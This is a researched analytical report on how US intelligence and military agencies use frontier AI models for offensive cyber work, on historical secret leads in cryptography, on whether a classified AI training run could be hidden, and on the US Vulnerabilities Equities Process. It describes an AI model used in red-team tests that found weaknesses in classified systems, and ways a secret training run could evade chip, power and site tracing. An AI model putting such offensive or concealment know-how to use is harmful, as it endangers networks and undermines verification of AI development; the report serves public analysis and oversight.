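Human operators decide when to continue, when to wait and when to leave to avoid detection, but they also limit how much an agency can do. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the modest military record of cyberattacks to limits on how fast analysts can prepare targets, how fast operators can write exploits, how many campaigns a team can run at once, and how quickly it can rebuild its tools after using them. The paper argues that AI can raise these limits. Several of its authors have an interest in the argument because they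 work for companies that sell AI security products or build offensive agents, but the bottlenecks they name are plausible.

One small piece of evidence is that an AI agent at the army's 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, as MeriTalk reported in November 2026. The figure comes from the officer whose team built the agent, and it doesn't show whether the work was as good.

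Real operations also give an agency feedback that test ranges don't. AISI's ranges had no human defenders, whereas an operator on a live network can learn which actions set off an alarm and how the security team reacted. A model's developer would value such records but usually can't see them because of secrecy rules, so they may improve the agency's agent software without improving the next commercial model.

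The feedback is also less complete than it sounds. Bahrami and colleagues point out that the military has no accepted way to measure the effects of a cyberattack. A six-hour power cut counts as "disruption" and a destroyed substation as "damage", even if the power cut costs a great deal. Spies can judge success more easily because they can see whether they got the documents they wanted. They can also wait, whereas a military attack has to work at a set hour, alongside troops or aircraft, and preferably more than once. A model can speed up the work, but the agency still has to provide reliable access to the right machine at that hour.

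### The public evidence on how agencies use these models

The table grades each claim by its source. "Official" means a document or statement an agency issued in its own name, "named" means an identified person, and "anonymous" means people whose identities only the reporters know.

| Claim | Who stands behind it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command plans staff access to language models at several levels of classification | Its budget request | Official |
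| Cyber Command is building systems that can switch between models | Its chief AI officer | Named |
| The NSA wants access to every model | Its deputy director | Named |
| Cyber Command and the NSA have a joint task force for top-secret networks | Three people who spoke to Politico | Anonymous |
| The NSA uses Mythos Preview | Two people who spoke to Axios | Anonymous |
| The NSA uses Mythos for attacks, with help from Anthropic engineers | People who spoke to the Financial Times | Anonymous |
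| The start-up Twenty has military and intelligence contracts | Its chief executive | Named |

An official or named source can still be wrong or self-serving. The grade indicates only whether someone can be held accountable for the claim.

Cyber Command is testing commercial models while it builds infrastructure that lets operators switch between models from any developer. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, its first chief AI officer, described the plan in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), and said the range includes open-source Chinese models and "very boutique" ones. The ability to switch is a sensible precaution after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and it suits a command that expects to use other people's models for years. But the infrastructure was still unfinished, and Novotny gave no test results.

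He was clearer about limits. He said that existing military rules on hospitals, schools and other civilian sites also apply to AI, and that staff check that a model follows them. He added that the command was trying out different amounts of human oversight but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". Promises from a named officer are better than no public statement, but outsiders can't inspect how the command keeps them.

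In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all models," according to GovCIO Media & Research, which also reported that the agency is buying more AI systems and developing more of its own. *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency was in active talks with leading developers. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that Kosiba didn't say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme, in which the NSA has a key role.

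Rudd had announced the joint task force to staff in an internal email. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise. Its job is to work out how to run Silicon Valley's models safely on "high-side" networks, those with the highest classification. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* relays these details from Politico. The account is anonymously sourced but credible, since Novotny and Kosiba have publicly described the same aim. It suggests that work on getting models onto these networks was still at an early stage when Mythos Preview came out.

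Axios' *Scoop* cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, but it was unclear how. Other organisations with the model were mostly scanning their own systems for flaws. The later Financial Times story about attacks reported that Anthropic's engineers at the NSA adapted the model and guided the agency in using it. One person close to the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

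The claim that the NSA had the model is well supported, because accounts of the tests on classified systems agree. The agency may also have used it to break into a foreign network, but the public evidence for that is thin. Saying the model "would be useful" doesn't show that an operation was completed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* notes that it isn't clear whether the engineers have any part in active operations. TechSpot adds that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story and that Anthropic didn't comment.

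If the AI laboratory's engineers are at the NSA, they bring knowledge that usually stays inside the laboratory, such as how to set the model up for long tasks and why it fails. The NSA supplies the targets and the legal authority.

Some of the work goes to specialised contractors. Former military hackers and security professionals founded Twenty in 2024 to help the armed forces automate ways of breaking into computer networks. In summer 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). In June 2026 it raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, bringing its total funding to $138 million. Twenty's chief executive, Joseph Lin, says in Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* that the company exists "to industrialize cyber warfare". He confirms that it has contracts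 with the military and the intelligence agencies but gives no details.

Twenty hasn't said which models it uses. SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber warfare startup Twenty raises $100M at $1B valuation* (2026) reasons that it probably isn't building its own frontier model, since the hardware for one costs billions of dollars. It is more likely building software around other companies' models. Twenty says its systems automate tasks that can take people weeks and leave the important judgments to humans, but no independent test backs this up. Its $1 billion valuation reflects what investors hope the Pentagon will buy, and its known contracts are worth little more than 1 per cent of that amount.

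Military agencies wanted to automate this work before the current models existed. Project IKE, which grew out of a DARPA programme called Plan X, was meant to show commanders the state of networks and of their own cyber teams, and to help them plan operations. It was planning software, and it is weak evidence of how good the agencies' AI is today.

### What Senator Warner said about Mythos

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a public hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said Rudd had told him this. Constantin points out that Warner was arguing that developers should have to submit their models for testing before release, so a striking example suited his purpose. The programme for the hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists one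 witness from a trade association, three from policy organisations and none representing the NSA.

After The Economist quoted Warner, people on social media soon spread the claim that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then said it would be a mistake to take the words literally and he should have added caveats. He said the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He later wrote that a US official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd. Mythos had been part of a red-team exercise on internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

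On 23 June, an official told reporters that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026).

The accounts agree only that authorised testers used Mythos on classified US systems and that it helped to find weaknesses quickly. They disagree about whether anyone broke in. In ShedBook's case, finding a weakness would mean noticing that the reservation page lacks a check, while breaking in would mean using that gap to cancel every booking for Saturday.

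The meaning of the result depends on several facts. A red team may start with an account inside the network, while a foreign spy would first have to get in, and many classified networks have no connection to the internet. "Almost all" could mean six systems or six hundred. The testers may have done much of the work themselves. It also matters how long the same people would have taken without Mythos, or with another model. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the government that month that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, but their point is fair, since nobody has published results that compare the models on these systems.

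The testers were also searching the agencies' own systems, with permission. The test gives some reason to think Mythos would help against a foreign government's network, but the testers may have had documents, passwords or copies of the software that they wouldn't have abroad.

Readers can look up the number of attempts, the starting conditions and even the set-up mistakes for AISI's ranges. When Anthropic reports a flaw in open-source software, the maintainer can repeat the steps to check whether it is real. The records of the tests on classified US government systems describe weaknesses that the agencies have good reason not to publish before repairing them. But the agencies also haven't disclosed facts that would probably help an attacker very little, such as whether the testers began inside the network. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press, and the White House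 and the Defense Department didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions for *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

The available evidence is a named senator's account of a private conversation and a correction from unnamed officials. Warner may have exaggerated by accident, or the officials may have played down an embarrassing result. Nobody outside the classified system can determine which account is right. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, describes the same difficulty with the NSA's AI more widely. It lists a few known uses, from language processing to monitoring the agency's own analysts, and then writes, "Unfortunately, that's about all we know."

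### Where the agencies plausibly lead

The agencies' clearest lead over companies is in real operations. They can legally act against foreign networks, and they have the access, target knowledge and operators to do it. This lead doesn't depend on any one model, so it would hold even if the Financial Times story turned out to be wrong. They don't have the same lead over other states, including China, whose hackers have the same kind of authority from their own governments.

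Agencies almost certainly have better data on foreign targets and on what happens during an intrusion, but whether they have better agent software is unknown. Their interest in contractors and the reported presence of Anthropic's engineers suggest they want outside help with the software, and Army Cyber Command began building its agents only in April 2026.

The public evidence suggests that companies have the strongest general model. A deputy director wants access to all the models, and a command is willing to consider Chinese ones. This suggests that they don't have anything better, although they might say the same in public if they did.

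Agencies don't reliably get first access to commercial models. A developer's own staff use a model before anyone else, and the NSA's red teams got Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, alongside private companies. According to Defense One, the red teams and some NSA analysts then lost access in June 2026 because of restrictions the US government had placed on Anthropic.

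## Whether a classified programme could be ahead without anyone knowing

States have secretly been ahead of the public before, once for about 16 years. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, because some of the people involved later published what they knew. A frontier model needs a building full of specialised chips, but those cryptographic advances did not. A classified programme is therefore more likely to have a hidden lead in data, agent software or exploits than in the general model.

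### Three secret leads in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key first. James Ellis, who worked on codes at GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that distributing those keys was a problem for the armed forces. He had read a wartime report about a telephone system in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line and then subtracted it. An eavesdropper heard only the noise, although the two speakers shared no key. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, proved within a few minutes that they could in theory, and wrote up the proof in January 1970.

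His colleagues found the practical methods. Clifford Cocks described one in November 1973 that relied on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Malcolm Williamson later found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. In a small example, Ana and Ben openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. Ana secretly chooses 6, multiplies six 3s together, divides by 17 and sends Ben the remainder, 15. Ben secretly chooses 7, does the same with seven 3s and sends back 11. Ana then multiplies six 11s together and Ben multiplies seven 15s. After dividing by 17, both have a remainder of 8, which is their key. An eavesdropper sees 15 and 11 but not the secret choices, and nobody knows a practical way to work them out when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

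Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the general idea in June 1976 and the key exchange that November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's method. GCHQ revealed its earlier discoveries only in December 1997.

The public probably lost little during those first few years. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics without understanding its importance. Its staff didn't think of digital signatures, which let a stranger check who sent a message, and the first military device to use the technique dates from the 1980s. Robert Hannigan, GCHQ's director in 2016, said the start was also slow because computer processing was expensive. His *Front doors and strong locks* (2016) credits open academic work and the internet industry with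 making strong encryption available to everyone.

The loss would have been much greater if outside researchers had given up, as Hellman's colleagues urged him to do. *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA* (Waters, 2010) reports that they told him he would never find anything new because the NSA had a massive budget and decades of experience.

The second lead concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s after a bank asked it to protect data from cash machines. DES mixes a message with a secret key by flipping the message's bits wherever the key has a 1. Suppose an attacker gets the machine to encrypt two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. The same key k flips the same positions in both, so the difference between them survives:

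(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker predicts how this difference will change as it passes through the rest of the cipher, then uses the pairs that match the prediction to work out parts of the key.

Coppersmith (1994), one of the IBM designers of DES, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and strengthened DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design reasons secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. The public learned of the method from *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990).

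DES protected its users from an attack they had never heard of. Biham and Shamir could break a version with eight rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could also break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key, but the real cipher has 16. Even their later attack on the full cipher needed more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but these independent results support his account.

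Users of other ciphers had no such protection. Researchers used related methods to break two versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, in 1988 and 1990. The silence also led many people to suspect that DES contained a deliberate weakness.

The third case is Flame, spyware that security companies found in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update. Microsoft's signing system signed only a short fingerprint of a file, calculated with a formula called MD5. Flame's makers created two certificates with the same fingerprint, got Microsoft's system to sign the harmless one, and transferred the signature to the other.

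Marc Stevens, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, found that Flame's developers had used an unpublished version of an attack he had helped to invent. He called it "world-class cryptanalysis". Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed the attack in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* and were less impressed. They saw no sign of superior techniques, and the attack needed about 40,000 hours on a single processor core, some 27 times the estimate for the best published attack.

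Flame's makers forged the certificate in February 2010, eight months after Stevens and his colleagues released their own attack code. They may have started work before that release, so they could have had a short lead, though nobody can now measure it. Their use of the attack stayed secret for 27 months. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 but had overlooked one licensing service, and it fixed this only after others discovered Flame. Until then, any other skilled attacker could have forged a certificate the same way.

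| Discovery | In secret | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of encryption without a shared key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Practical method, later known as RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange, by date of written report | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | July 1990 | About 16 years |
| Attack used in Flame | February 2010 | Similar code in June 2009 | None shown |

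The three months in the table understate Williamson's lead, because Ellis says he had the idea much earlier than he wrote it up.

### How large the NSA's lead was

These cases are a biased sample because a secret lead becomes known only after somebody reveals it or outsiders find traces of it. Other leads may have lasted longer without being discovered.

Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, estimated in 2010 that the agency was still ahead of public cryptographers by "a small handful of years, on average". He explained, "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study." Shamir, on the same panel, was unconvinced. He had searched hundreds of titles, including some from declassified NSA journals, and found no significant research on public-key cryptography. Snow replied that people who invent things in parallel may use different words for them.

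Snow himself said that the gap had been huge in the 1980s but that the NSA had been losing ground for 20 years, as Pickens reports in *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*. Blaze (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, points to an internal NSA paper from 1989 that already took the growth of outside expertise as a fact. Those in the paper who opposed sharing technology with other countries relied less on better mathematics than on how slowly the outside world put good ideas into practice. Flame later succeeded for a similar reason. Microsoft was still using MD5 in one place years after researchers had published its weakness.

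Even an agency that is ahead can't be sure of it. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history from the NSA's historical centre, quotes Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician who worried in 1979 that others would discover ideas known "(as we suppose) only to us". Kibler was right to qualify his claim, since Diffie and Hellman had already caught up with GCHQ without its help.

### Why the same conditions don't hold for frontier models

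GCHQ's discoveries came from three people. Coppersmith names ten developers at IBM. Flame's attack needed the most equipment, about 560 processor cores for each three-day attempt, but Fillinger and Stevens considered that possible for a university group. In each case the method could be written down in a report and kept secret, and it kept its value until somebody else found it.

A finished frontier model can also be stored in secret, since it is only a very large file, but training one takes far more people and equipment than discovering a technique like differential cryptanalysis. A model also loses its value much sooner. If the length of hacking task that the best models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in early 2026, then a year from now the best model will handle tasks about six times as long as today's leading model can. IBM stayed ahead for 16 years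 after a single discovery, differential cryptanalysis, whereas a secret AI programme would have to train a new model, probably a larger one, at least every year or so.

Snow's advantage of reading everything and publishing nothing is also weaker in AI, because the leading AI companies keep many of their methods confidential, whereas university cryptographers published theirs. An intelligence agency can download any open-weight model, but it can't learn how to build the best closed one by reading papers.

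### The size of a secret training run

Suppose a classified programme wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies rarely publish how many operations they use to train their models, and outside estimates are rough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, warns that its estimate for the 2025 model Grok 4 depends largely on often vague statements from xAI, the model's developer.

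If the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the computers must perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that first shipped in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, after allowing for time spent waiting for data. The run would therefore need about 145,000 of these chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, including the servers that house them. At that rate, 145,000 chips would need 188 megawatts, and cooling and other losses would bring the total to 200 megawatts or more.

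The programme could use fewer chips for longer. Over 300 days, it would need only about 48,000 chips and 65 to 70 megawatts, but the extra 200 days would erode much of its lead. At the rate of progress AISI reports, the best commercial models would become able to complete tasks about 2.6 times as long in those 200 days.

Newer chips do more work each, so fewer are needed, but the runs are also growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing used to train the most notable models had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. One more year of growth at that rate would raise the requirement from 145,000 H100s to nearly 600,000, or the equivalent in newer chips. The estimate covers only the final run, and developers need more computing for experiments beforehand and for running the model afterwards.

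### Which traces the programme could hide

The chips would come from a handful of suppliers, who know more about their customers than outsiders do. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, according to the paper, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A programme with 145,000 chips would need about a seventh of those, and they are probably scattered among many owners. The paper concludes that hiding 100,000 H100s or their equivalent would be difficult but can't be ruled out.

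Power use and buildings are harder to conceal than a purchase. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide could draw more than 10 megawatts. A 200-megawatt site would be among the larger ones, and a power company would notice it. A military could generate the electricity itself, though, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much.

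*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares places to hide a training run on 100,000 chips. Putting the chips under water is possible, but large runs need a lot of hands-on repair, which is very hard to do there. A mine would be easier to work in. Ordinary industrial buildings would be the easiest, because deliveries and staff coming and going wouldn't look unusual.

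These studies examine whether one country could hide a project from other countries' intelligence services. Hiding a programme only from the country's own public is easier, because the government can pay for it from a classified budget, bind suppliers to secrecy and build openly on a military base. Neighbours and people viewing satellite images would see a data centre, but they couldn't tell whether it was training a model to hack or sorting intercepted messages. Public lists of AI supercomputers wouldn't settle the matter either, since the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* captured only 10 to 20 per cent of them.

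The people involved are probably the hardest part of a classified programme to hide. It would need specialists who can train large models, and their former colleagues would notice if several of them left for jobs they couldn't discuss. Every technician and supplier who knew the programme's purpose could also leak it.

Nobody has measured how long a classified programme could stay secret. A building's purpose might remain hidden for years. A single training run of 100 days could finish before outsiders worked out what was happening, so a short lead is possible. Staying ahead would require further runs, and the additional purchases and people each one needed would increase the risk of exposure. Using the model would increase it further, because a victim may find the attacker's tools, as Flame's victims did after a little over two years.

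A government could avoid most of these traces by asking an AI company to train a special model in the company's own data centres. Published estimates of computing use wouldn't reveal it. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer estimates the total computing used by each of five leading developers, but doesn't break that total down by job. But the company would then have the same model, or at least know how to build it, so the government could be ahead of the public but not of the company.

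In theory, a much larger national project could get ahead of the companies. Epoch AI estimates from projected spending that a US project could pool the equivalent of about 27 million H100s and perform around 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, 600 times as many as in the example above. But it would have to take chips from services used by millions of people, who would notice within hours.

### Leads that need no such run

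An agency can further train an existing model on secret records of intrusions or foreign networks. If that took 1 per cent of the computing in the example, it would need about 1,450 chips for 100 days and 2 megawatts of power, and the equipment would fit in an ordinary building. If the agency started with an open-weight model, no company would need to know. The resulting model might be worse than the best commercial model at most tasks but better at breaking into one kind of military network.

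Agent software resembles Ellis's discovery even more closely. A few programmers could write it, copy it onto a laptop and keep using it as each new model arrived. A good method for checking a model's guesses, for instance, might make every later model more useful. Chip sales and power use would not reveal it. Outsiders could still find the same method independently, perhaps within months, because so many companies are building AI agents.

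An agency that keeps exploits to itself gains an even narrower lead, because each exploit works only against particular software. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process can allow an agency to keep the underlying flaw secret. A single such exploit can be more useful in a given operation than a better model, as long as the target still runs the flawed software.

An agency with early access to an unreleased company model has a lead over everyone who has to wait. If it gets the model four months before the public, it can spend those months searching foreign software for flaws, and it can keep the flaws it found once the model is released. An agency that combined all four could do things nobody else could, without having trained a frontier model.

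AI may also bring back the older kind of lead, based on a secret discovery. A state that used a strong model to find an attack like Anthropic's on the two new encryption standards could keep it secret, as GCHQ did with its discoveries. Its main problem would be that other people have similar models and may use them to look for the same attack.

### The "capability gap" in the presidential memorandum

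The clearest official evidence about who is ahead is NSPM-11, a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The White House published its unclassified text as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce. That phrase could mean that either side is behind, but buying more commercial models would make sense only if the government were.

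Other parts of the memorandum support this interpretation. It directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, and allows them to develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. It also orders a plan for high-security AI computing facilities, and a set of contract rules for the companies that supply the models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a summary for the public, adds that eight AI companies agreed in May to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks.

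An unclassified memorandum needn't describe the most secret work, however, and this one calls for a classified annex within 90 days. It also concerns what a very large workforce can use, and one small team could be ahead of the public while most of that workforce was behind. Official texts can omit such a lead. When the US government published the entire DES cipher in the 1970s, the announcement didn't mention that the cipher's designers knew an attack that outsiders wouldn't publish until 1990. A state with a secret lead would also have good reason to let its rivals think it was behind.

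That reply is strong if the supposed lead is small, but weak if it is large. A team could easily have better agent software or a set of unusual exploits without contradicting anything in the memorandum. A secret general model that beat the best commercial ones is harder to reconcile with it. A government that had such a model could give its own workforce access, at least on top-secret networks, and would have less need to rush purchases from several companies. It might still buy commercial models as a cover, or because its own was too secret to share widely, but that would be an expensive way to keep the secret, and no public evidence suggests it is happening.

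## What the public loses and gains when a state keeps a software flaw secret

The flaws that an intelligence agency keeps secret are usually in software that the public also uses. While the agency uses a flaw to spy, every other user of the software remains vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. The United States weighs the value of spying against public security case by case in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and is one of the few governments that have published their rules for doing so.

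### How the US government decides

The government created the process in 2010 but kept it classified until 2014, when researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it for spying. Intelligence officials denied this, and revealed the process to show that they would have disclosed such a flaw. But the process had barely worked until then, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA had reviewed the flaws it knew of, and not in the way the rules required.

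The current US rules, set out in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, date from November 2017. Under them, agencies should disclose a newly discovered flaw unless they can show an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents them as a response to calls for openness after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked top-secret NSA attack tools.

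Suppose an NSA analyst finds the missing check in ShedBook. The process then has five steps:

1. The NSA sends a description of the flaw to the secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The NSA also runs the secretariat.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies on the Equities Review Board.
3. Those agencies have five business days to reply if the decision would affect their own work, whether defensive or offensive.
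4. If they disagree, they discuss the case with experts, and if that fails the board votes. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council, which advises the president.
5. If the board decides to disclose, the NSA has seven business days to tell Ben. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders every year. It has to reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw.

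The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy. It may tell selected users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker by unspecified "indirect means".

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. The CIA and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and Cyber Command, have an obvious use for flaws. Commerce, Energy and the Treasury have more reason to want them fixed. Neither Ben nor the tool libraries have a seat. Civil liberties groups objected to the lack of outsiders in 2016, when a lawsuit made the earlier charter public.

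Members consider how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, and ask whether another method would work as well. They also consider how industry and foreign governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw. The charter assigns no weights to these factors. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. Even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines without its knowledge.

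An agency can withhold a flaw from the board if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar promise, but it must report the exclusion to the board's chair. The charter also excludes poor configuration, although CERT/CC counts that as a vulnerability. For example, if a library had protected ShedBook with the password "ladder", the NSA could use the password for years without asking the board.

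### What the published count leaves out

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 flaws disclosed to software makers or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had decided to keep secret in an earlier year. The law also requires a count of how many the makers later patched, but the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

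This one-page document was the first official count. Congress had asked for figures going back to 2018, but by early 2025 only those for 2023 were public. The 2023 figures don't include the number of flaws the board reviewed, the number it kept secret, or the number that agencies excluded from review. A classified version goes to the congressional intelligence committees, though an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member, said it wasn't enough for proper oversight either.

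Officials used to say that the board disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed. In 2023 it disclosed 29 new flaws. It would have kept about 3 others if those 29 were 90 per cent of the new flaws it reviewed, or another 29 if they were half, and the published count doesn't show which. Even a correct percentage would be a poor measure of the danger to the public, because a board that disclosed 99 minor flaws and kept one that opens most of the world's office computers would have a disclosure rate of 99 per cent.

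The 10 reconsidered flaws are more informative, since they prove that the government had been keeping at least that many. But nobody outside the government knows how long it had kept them or why it decided to disclose them. If it did so because someone else had started using them, knowing how long each had been secret would help show how often others find the flaws an agency keeps.

Only the reporting duty is set by law, so a president can change the rest of the process by changing the policy, though the government has to notify the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zero Day he could imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them.

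### What a kept flaw is worth and how others get it

Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduces the White House's case for keeping some flaws secret. Rob Joyce, then its cybersecurity coordinator, argued that exploits help the government identify attackers, gather evidence of crimes and respond to adversaries. The public can benefit without knowing about it. If the NSA reads a foreign ministry's ShedBook bookings and sees forty lorries reserved near a border for Saturday, it may be able to warn the people on the other side. An agency can also use a single flaw to spy on chosen targets, which does less damage to privacy than weakening encryption for all users.

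The gains from keeping a flaw secret are usually classified, so outsiders can't compare them with the harm. The harm begins when someone else learns of the flaw, whether by finding it independently, stealing it from the agency holding it, or seeing the agency use it and copying the method.

The first of these, rediscovery, is the easiest to put into numbers. Let *h* be the chance that someone else finds a given flaw in any one year. The chance that nobody finds it in that year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that nobody finds it for *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance that others know about the flaw after *T* years is therefore:

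1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With *h* = 0.057, the best-known estimate, this comes to about 16 per cent after three years. If *h* were 0.5, it would be about 88 per cent. The 0.5 rate only illustrates what many capable AI systems might do, and nobody has measured it.

The formula treats every flaw and every year alike, and it doesn't cover theft. If *s* is the yearly chance of theft, the probability that nobody finds or steals a flaw in a given year is (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*). With *h* = 0.057 and an invented 2 per cent for *s*, the three-year risk rises from 16 to 21 per cent. However, a thief may take a whole collection at once, so the risk of theft doesn't average out across many flaws as the risk of rediscovery does.

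### Two studies of rediscovery

The figure of 0.057 comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits that a private group, code-named BUSBY, had collected between 2002 and 2016. They found that about 40 per cent of the underlying flaws had become public over the full 14 years. An organisation would normally discard exploits for publicly known flaws at regular intervals, so they also calculated the share of flaws that became public in each interval. The median was 5.76 per cent for one-year intervals and 0.87 per cent for 90-day intervals.

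The same study contains evidence for a higher rate. For 127 exploits with known dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated how long each flaw survived before someone else disclosed it. The average was 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. If the risk is the same every year, that average gives an *h* of about 0.135, more than twice the well-known figure.

The two results differ because they come from different calculations. The 5.76 per cent is a median across years, so a few bad years hardly affect it. It is also a share of a larger set, which includes exploits whose status was uncertain and exploits that ordinary software changes had disabled. The survival analysis left those out, which probably makes its estimate of the risk too high. The true rate for this collection may well lie between the two.

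Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published *Taking Stock* at Harvard the same year. They examined more than 4,300 serious flaws in web browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and counted how often a second person independently reported the same flaw. They estimated that 15 to 20 per cent were reported again within a year. For Android, the rate reached about 20 per cent within 90 days.

| Source of the yearly rate | *h* | Known to others after 3 years | After 5 years |
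|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly median | 0.057 | 16% | 25% |
| Ablon and Bogart, implied by average life | 0.135 | 35% | 52% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, low | 0.15 | 39% | 56% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, high | 0.20 | 49% | 67% |
| Assumed, for illustration only | 0.50 | 88% | 97% |

The Harvard rates cover the first year, and the later columns assume that they would stay the same.

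The studies disagree mainly because they compare different people. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret collection of flaws with those that became public. They suggest that people who keep flaws private may look for different ones from people who publish, or use different methods, since automated testing often finds different flaws from manual analysis. Herr and his co-authors compared people who report flaws openly, often for a reward, and who tend to search the same popular programs with similar tools, which makes duplicates more likely. Earlier estimates of the duplicate rate cited by Ablon and Bogart range from 0.08 per cent for well-tested software to about 10 per cent a year.

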